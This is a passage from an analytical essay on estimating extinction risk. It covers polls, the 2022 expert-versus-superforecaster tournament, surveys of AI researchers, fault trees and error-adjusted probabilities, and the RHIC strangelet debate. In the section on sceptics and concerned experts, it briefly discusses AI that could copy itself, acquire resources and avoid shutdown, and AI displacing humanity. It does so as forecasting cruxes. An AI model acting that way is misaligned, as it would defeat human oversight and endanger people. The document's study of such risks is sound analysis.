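The 73 per cent figure measures how many people are concerned, not the probability of extinction. Concern combines how likely someone thinks an event is with how bad it would be and how much it has been on their mind. A parent who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be very concerned, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. A fatalist might put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent and see no point in worrying. The same poll result could therefore come from a public whose estimates are mostly low or mostly high.

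Asking for a probability helps only a little. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although the difference was not statistically significant. The American mean was 20 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. A newspaper could accurately report either 5 or 20 per cent as what the average American thinks. The answer format can make a far larger difference, as the tournament organisers found when they asked for odds instead of percentages.

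People's stated probabilities are also only loosely connected to their priorities. About 63 per cent of Americans in one of Coleman's surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When participants in another survey ranked reducing extinction risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority. Asking some participants to first consider a threat to a single city lowered the median answer from 20 to 9.5 per cent. By their own standard, more of these participants should have put extinction first, but they gave it no more priority than the control group did.

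A poll answer may not express a firm belief. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll of May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8 per cent named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay, as someone who firmly believed the end was near might have done.

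Even sincere answers would add little to an estimate of the risk from AI, because most respondents have no evidence about it beyond what they have read or heard. Their concern can rise after a successful film even if the technology hasn't changed, and it may not rise when engineers discover a serious flaw that nobody has reported. Officials can use a poll to learn whether voters would accept strict rules on AI, but to estimate how much danger those rules would remove, they have to ask people who have studied the technology or have a record of accurate forecasts.

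## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that name through accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

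Karger told 80,000 Hours that COVID-19 was one reason for the tournament. Some people claimed afterwards to have foreseen the pandemic, but he and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what a large group had expected about such dangers. They also found that writers used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction, so the team spent about six months on definitions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

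### How the tournament worked

Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the expert teams with the superforecaster teams, and participants debated and revised again. In the last stage, each merged team read the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and had a final chance to revise. Everyone had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered some or all of 45 shorter-range questions, and wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

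Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that resolved in 2024 and 2030. Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about 2100, so for the distant questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a skill they called "intersubjective accuracy". They also offered bonuses for written arguments that persuaded other people.

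The experts were not a cross-section of their professions. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk, and only 14 specialised in biological threats, eight of them graduate students. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited the full report as showing that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. They also reported that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

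### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives median forecasts. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
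| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About 0.004% |

The last row, on natural extinction, is Karger's favourite. He had wondered whether experts would be gloomier about everything, but they were not gloomier about this. People can estimate the risk from millions of years of physical evidence, and both groups may well have looked up the same figures. Where there was no such record, the experts' estimates were about seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

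The groups were also much closer on what AI would be able to do than on how much harm it would cause. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. But the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of the world economy growing by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent. Superforecasters tended to think that regulators, firms and ordinary caution would slow the technology before it could cause great change or destruction.

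Williams found something similar for biological risks. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to a pandemic from an engineered virus, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about how one might start, such as through a laboratory leak or an attack with a biological weapon. She suggests that some people may not have connected their overall estimate to their estimates of the parts, or that the experts may have had in mind a route nobody asked about, such as an AI releasing a virus. This kind of mismatch is a good first place to look for the influence of an inherited story, because a general sense of doom could raise the overall estimate without changing the estimates of the parts. But an unlisted route would produce the same mismatch, and the organisers could have tested for one by asking about "any other cause".

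### Four months without agreement

Neither group changed the other's estimates much, which is odd if both were weighing evidence impartially. If a superforecaster learns that a well-informed, honest specialist puts a risk at eight times her own figure, that estimate is evidence she should consider, even if she finds the specialist's arguments weak. The specialist should likewise treat her lower figure as evidence.

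Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI is harmless until it becomes very capable and then suddenly becomes dangerous.

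Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous team-mates and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another had never changed his mind about anything difficult in a comment thread and wished for video calls. A third wondered whether fixed teams had made people stubborn. The following year, the organisers tried a more intensive format that included video calls, but it did not bring agreement either.

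### Whether better forecasters see less danger

Many readers took the tournament as a reason to worry less. They reasoned that the superforecasters' lower figures were probably better because superforecasters had a record of accuracy.

The results for intersubjective accuracy, the ability to predict other people's answers, seemed to strengthen the case. Clancy reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4 per cent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. He reasons that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments.

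A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1 per cent, and everyone's guess at it falls halfway between their own forecast and the true figure. Someone who believes 0.1 per cent will guess 0.55 and miss by less than half a point. Someone who believes 25 per cent will guess 13 and miss by 12 points. The second person would look like a poor judge of other people even if the real risk were 25 per cent. Superforecasters are also a fairly small community who have spent years comparing forecasts, so they had an advantage in predicting each other.

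By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, a count that apparently treats each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on those questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

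Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each had given to the results that in fact occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
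| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts' view of AI by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the tests were independent.

The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. In both fields the experts had expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which left them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. This pattern is relevant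 to Hughes because it could reflect a general optimism about technology, though the AI and climate questions may have gone to different experts, who had different reasons for their forecasts.

The most important result for the argument about danger is that people who scored well on the resolved questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation would need to be above roughly 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. But a weak relationship would not justify preferring an estimate eight times lower.

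The short-range questions were also an odd test for this purpose. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend line. A good score shows some skill at judging how quickly familiar things change, but it is little evidence of whether a person would recognise the start of something unfamiliar.

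So superforecasters have lost much of their claim to special authority on AI, and the experts have not gained it. One reader of the original announcement noted that some other forecasters with excellent records, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though he admitted that the sample was tiny and hand-picked.

The 2022 figures for AI are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since gone well beyond the Olympiad result that superforecasters had thought so unlikely. A survey after the tournament gives some indication of how participants would respond to faster progress. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI at 0.225 per cent, but at 1 per cent if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Experts went from 2 to 6 per cent. By their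 own reasoning, rapid progress should raise both groups' estimates severalfold and still leave the experts' estimate six times as high as the superforecasters'.

### Fear of AI and fear of asteroids

Participants who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. Some of this correlation makes sense because AI could help terrorists design a virus. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon therefore has a reason to worry about pandemics as well.

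Clancy looked for a danger with no such link. He compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried on the chance that natural catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, solar flares and supervolcanoes, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The most worried third put it at 0.14 per cent and the least worried third at 0.01 per cent. He calls this "correlated pessimism".

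AI does not cause volcanic eruptions, so Clancy infers that a general outlook is influencing the answers, and that either the experts are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks the experts are more likely to be wrong. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may well choose to study them, and their work won't correct the pessimism because forecasts about catastrophes rarely come due. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general will find out when their forecasts fail.

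This is the closest the tournament comes to measuring Hughes's depressive error. But nobody asked the participants about the end of the world in any religious or utopian sense, and the pattern could have other causes.

A person's forecasts for different catastrophes may all depend on a belief about institutions. How many people die after a huge eruption depends on food stocks, trade and whether governments keep working, so someone who thinks societies break easily should give higher figures for eruptions, wars and rogue AI alike. Karger raised this possibility himself. If the belief is mistaken, it will make all of that person's estimates wrong, but people can check it against the history of famines and wars.

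Another possible explanation is that people use different numbers for risks they consider negligible. One person might write 0.1 per cent where another writes 0.001 per cent. Members of the public gave very different answers when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. If participants had even a little of the same trouble, those who used larger numbers for negligible risks would seem more pessimistic about every remote danger. People who worry about AI may also have read more about supervolcanoes, since the same books cover both.

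Clancy's inference from worried participants to experts is also shaky, because he sorted people by how much they feared AI, not by profession. When Karger sorted them by profession, experts and superforecasters agreed about natural extinction, and he concluded that experts were not uniformly gloomier. The two findings can both be correct, since Clancy's concerns the death of a tenth of humanity and Karger's the death of nearly everyone. But only Clancy's supports a charge of bias, and that charge applies to worried superforecasters as well as worried experts.

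Selection may have affected the superforecasters too. Clancy says he can't see why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments. One possible reason is the success of the no-change rule. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who puts it at 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without being contradicted by events. Forecasters in tournaments discover their errors quickly on elections but very slowly on rare disasters, so tournaments could easily favour those who expect too little to happen.

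Even if Clancy is right about the bias, it is unclear how much it should lower an estimate. The worried third estimated the risk of natural catastrophes at 14 times the unworried third's figure. If their pessimism multiplies every estimate by 14, then an estimate of 3 per cent for extinction by AI should fall to about 0.2 per cent, below even the superforecasters' figure. If it adds the same amount to every estimate, 0.13 of a percentage point, then 3 per cent should fall only to 2.87 per cent. The data on asteroids can't show which of these is closer to the truth, and the range between them covers almost all of the gap between the groups' estimates.

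Clancy also cites a 2014 report in which specialists estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. This is only weak evidence that the middle estimates were exaggerated, because if they were right there was still about a 24 per cent chance of one attack or none. Only the high estimates fit this result poorly, since they imply a chance of about 3 per cent.

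Clancy's 2024 report asks whether faster science is worth the danger of new bioweapons, and the answer depends heavily on whose forecasts are right. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics 143 times as high as the superforecasters' do. On the experts' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of present-day welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy gives a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right, but he wrote before the results on forecasting accuracy, and his estimate now looks too high, at least where the risk depends on how fast AI improves.

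### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If the tournament failed because people were busy with dozens of questions, a small group with plenty of time to discuss one subject might do better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt in April and May 2023, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project and employs Clancy, suggested many of the concerned participants, and others came from the effective altruism movement.

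The sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. In some cases, argument had little to do with even this small change. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

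The researchers had four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed.

Misunderstanding was one, and they found moderate evidence against it, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

They then tested whether the groups had different near-term expectations. Participants proposed "cruxes", events that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds, and estimated the risk with and without each one. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance, and said their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 per cent chance, and their estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25 to about 23 per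 cent if it did not happen.

For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning whether METR had found the dangerous abilities would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average. If METR did find them, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The average narrows because of the more likely case, in which METR finds none and the pair move closer together.

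Other events would change only one side's estimate. If most people who had thought carefully about aligning AI with human aims agreed that someone had solved the problem in theory, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

The third hypothesis, about the longer term, had much more support. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90 per cent for the sceptics, 88 per cent for the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the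 population or make people's lives very bad.

The sceptics were not utopians, and they did not think people would certainly keep AI under control. Several regarded their own estimates as alarmingly high, and one thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance. They doubted the worried group's timing. Hughes and Kevin Kelly both suspected that people place the great event within their own lifetimes, and the worried group did expect it within a few decades. The two groups could not settle whether that expectation was a bias or a correct reading of the technology, although events in the three years since have fitted short timelines better than long ones.

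The researchers also found support for the fourth hypothesis, that the two groups disagreed because their worldviews differed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and saw AI as the next such newcomer, more intelligent than humans. This is the reference class problem again, and eight weeks of discussion did not solve it. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

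For each group, a change of mind by people like themselves was among the most informative events, which bears on whether these views are partly inherited from a community. Concerned participants said that if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, their own would fall from 25 to 6 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since trusted peers who change their minds have probably learned something. But it makes agreement within either camp weaker evidence than it would be if members had formed their views independently.

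The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common either view is. No one tested the participants' personalities either. A commenter on the earlier tournament had proposed doing so, guessing that people who are open to unusual ideas or prone to anxiety would give higher estimates. The next tournament could easily add a personality test and questions about end-of-world beliefs like those Billet and colleagues developed.

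### Asking AI researchers in larger numbers

Surveys reach far more specialists than a tournament can, but require much less of them. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers invited to a well-known 2022 survey replied. A low response rate matters a great deal when the subject attracts some people and puts off others. Suppose half of those who reply put extinction at 5 per cent or more. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 8.5 per cent, if none of the people who ignored the invitation would have agreed, to 91.5 per cent, if all of them would have. It is presumably somewhere in the middle, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where.

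Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and worded similar questions differently for different respondents. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance, while those asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave 2116. The two events seem unlikely to be 69 years apart.

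The questions about extinction had a similar flaw. Researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control the AI, the median was 10 per cent. This is the conjunction fallacy again, since the second event is a special case of the first. People often cite the 5 per cent median in public debate as what AI researchers believe, but it would be fairer to describe it as their answer to one particular wording of the question.

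A single survey also can't show whether researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have replied. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow expert predictions of AI progress over time. Unlike the tournament, such a panel can show whether people who expect disaster or paradise adjust their forecasts when AI does better or worse than they predicted. If someone's estimate of the danger never changes after such surprises, it is probably not based on the evidence.

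### Waiting for the answers

Some critics object to publishing probabilities of extinction at all. Karger answers that officials who debate these risks already assume some probability, and that a published figure at least lets people see where they differ. The tournament did this well, showing that the groups disagreed about how quickly AI would have effects and how institutions would respond. It also showed that both groups were wrong about AI benchmarks. It was never likely to settle which group is right about 2100, and that may still be unclear in 2100.

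A reader might think the experts' 6 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent forecasts of human extinction equally plausible. If humanity survives the century, her confidence in the experts' figure should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.99), or about 49 per cent, because both groups expected survival. She would learn only slightly more from a century without a catastrophe. The experts put the chance of one at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 9 per cent, so her confidence in the experts' figure would fall from 50 to about 47 per cent.

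Questions that resolve in 2030 can be more informative, provided the groups gave different answers. Both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then, so that result will not help readers choose between them. They differed on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this 9 per cent and superforecasters 1 per cent, and both figures look low now. If it happens, the same reader should move from 50 to 90 per cent in favour of the experts on the speed of AI progress. She would still need another way to judge whether rapid progress is dangerous, and the best question devised for that in the 2023 project would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues have published the calculators they used to score their questions and have invited readers to devise a better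 question.

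## Calculating the risk of an event that has never happened

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but other people can check how the forecaster arrived at it, though there is often little to check. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar disasters. It found that 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

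They also rated ten methods of estimation. The table gives their ratings for seven.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
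| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

In these informal ratings, the most rigorous methods are the hardest for a small research group to use, and the two easiest methods scored poorly on almost everything else.

### Counting impacts and near misses

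A danger is easiest to estimate when it has left a long record. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because researchers can calculate the danger. Researchers have records of thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises and extend the trend to impacts nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

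Extending a trend is much less reliable when the record is short. Suppose a certain kind of disaster kills at least a million people once a century. If disasters a thousand times as deadly are a thousand times rarer, one that kills at least a billion people will happen about once in 100,000 years. If they are only 32 times rarer, it will happen about once in 3,200 years. A few decades of data on small disasters could easily fit both trends. The example also shows why Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, insists that any probability of catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one.

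Conditions can also change after the record ends. Laboratories have become safer, so old accident rates overstate the current risk. Air travel and crowded cities may make the risk from pandemics higher than an estimate based on past ones.

Counting past events can also miss a real risk. If the chance of an asteroid of a certain size hitting the Earth is 0.004 a year, there is a 67 per cent chance that none will hit in a century, and a researcher who counted only hits would then find no evidence of the danger. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, recommends counting near misses too. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth and centred on it has a hundred times the area, so if we ignore gravity, about 40 such asteroids should pass through it in a century. Astronomers who counted them could divide by 100 to estimate about 0.4 hits a century, or 0.004 a year.

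Researchers have applied the same idea to nuclear war, but nobody can measure how close a false alarm came to starting one, because that depends on what a few frightened people would have done next. Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". The fear of sounding apocalyptic can lower people's estimates, just as Hughes worried that apocalyptic beliefs raise them.

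### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers developed fault trees to find out how a complicated system might fail. They write the failure at the top of a diagram and work backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate means several causes must occur together, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent. An "or" gate means any one cause is enough.

This event tree for accidental nuclear war uses invented numbers. A country has two serious false alarms a year. A second warning system fails to correct 1 per cent of them, and the country's leader orders a launch after 2 per cent of those uncorrected alarms. The yearly risk is 2 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, which is an average of one accidental war every 2,500 years.

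This calculation assumes that the second and third failures are independent. But suppose the country spends 5 per cent of its time in an international crisis, and that during a crisis the second system fails 10 per cent of the time and the leader launches in 20 per cent of cases. In calmer periods, both failures are rare enough to keep the overall averages at 1 and 2 per cent. The yearly risk is then about 0.21 per cent, or one war in 475 years. This is five times as high as before because the failures tend to happen together.

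Bayesian networks can represent such connections in a diagram where each event has a table showing how its probability depends on the events that lead to it. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly, though researchers had applied them to catastrophic flooding in China. Someone has to fill in all the tables, and where evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on that person's starting assumptions.

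People can use the same model of an accident and still disagree about its probability. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and separately Ron Fouchier, estimated the risk that research on making influenza viruses more dangerous would start a pandemic. They used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and the virus then escapes, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

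### Borrowed models and panels of experts

Some researchers adapt existing detailed scientific models, using influenza models to estimate what a virus like that of 1918 would do today and climate models to estimate the chance of extreme warming. Beard and colleagues rate this method highly when specialists do it well. Its weakness is that most of these models were built for ordinary conditions, so a catastrophe appears only among their most extreme results. Readers may take such a result as a warning or dismiss it as a fault in the model, depending on how worried or sceptical they are.

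When there is no suitable model, researchers can question experts in a structured way. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. In a newer procedure called IDEA, experts argue directly but give their final estimates anonymously. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use these methods more. Organizers later used a similar approach on a large scale in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where specialists and superforecasters ended with very different estimates.

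Good questioning can change or clarify experts' views, as David Manheim's interviews with specialists in infectious disease show. When he asked about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, the specialists disputed that this could ever happen. He challenged them to name a fundamental reason why not, then asked what properties such a disease would need. All but one came to accept that it was possible, and the exception now gave a reason, which was that public health services would always stop it. The specialists refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared for their reputations. This method is biased if the interviewer presses only people who say a catastrophe is impossible, so those who think it likely should face equally hard questions.

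Combining experts' answers can also create an estimate that none of them would defend. This can happen when each expert estimates both the chance that superintelligent AI will arrive and the chance that it would then cause extinction.

| | AI arrives | Extinction if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
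| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

A journalist who multiplied the first two medians would report a 25 per cent risk, but the experts' median for the whole event is 9 per cent.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Each of these methods produces a number that holds only if the reasoning behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways:

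P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true, we get:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if so. Then:

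P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Among a billion such reports, each on a different experiment, about 999 million would have sound arguments, and one of those experiments would end in disaster. The other million would have flawed arguments, and a thousand of those experiments would end in disaster, so almost all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Even if the report called a disaster impossible, the risk on these figures would still be about one in a million.

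A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably not too high. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in a large database, but one statistical model put the figure at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the best. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- The calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
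- The model may leave something out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because they had ignored reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

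If each of the argument's three parts has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the argument has about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing somewhere. But many errors would barely change the conclusion. Ord and colleagues mention an audit that found errors in 88 per cent of working spreadsheets, most of which presumably served their purpose. The important figure is how often an error is bad enough to overturn the conclusion, which is harder to count.

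The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. If a report puts a risk at 10 per cent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the corrected figure is only about 10.1 per cent even if an error would make disaster certain. The correction also applies to confident predictions of disaster. To justify a 99.9999 per cent probability of extinction, an argument must have less than a one in a million chance of being wrong, and few arguments about the future are that reliable.

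A second argument can reduce the danger from flaws in the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The risk in the example then falls to about two in a billion. If the two arguments share a mistaken assumption, the second reduces the danger much less.

### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to smash gold nuclei together in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers asked whether the machine might destroy the planet. The most discussed danger was a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that might turn any nucleus it met into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Theory suggested that dangerous strangelets could not exist. Physicists also looked for evidence that didn't depend entirely on this theory. They pointed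 out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

One group, led by Wit Busza, used the Moon's survival to set upper limits on the risk from ten years of running the collider. Another, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars explode. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent accepts that the theoretical case may be good enough by itself, but objects to what both groups said about their limits.

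Busza's group first wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent complained, and tightened the limit to 1 in 100,000. Kent multiplied the new limit by the six billion people then alive and got up to 60,000 expected deaths. Dar's main limit, 2 in 100 million, allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called this kind of calculation "absurd" when a journalist put it to him.

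Kent stresses that the 120 deaths are an upper limit, not an estimate, and that the real risk is zero if current theory is right. De Rújula's reaction is therefore hard to understand. Kent means only that a limit this weak cannot reassure anyone without support from the theory.

Kent also explains the first group's mistake convincingly. The Moon's survival is very strong evidence against a high risk at the collider, but hardly any evidence against a small one. If disaster at the collider were almost certain, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. This makes its survival seem like overwhelming evidence of safety. If the risk at the collider were 1 in 10,000, however, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of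 surviving.

Dar's group made a similar mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years. At their upper limit of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one, so the limit allowed a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth at some point.

### How safe is safe enough

Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable limit on risk before anyone proposed an experiment. He derived one from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. The equivalent limit for an accident that would kill everyone on Earth is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

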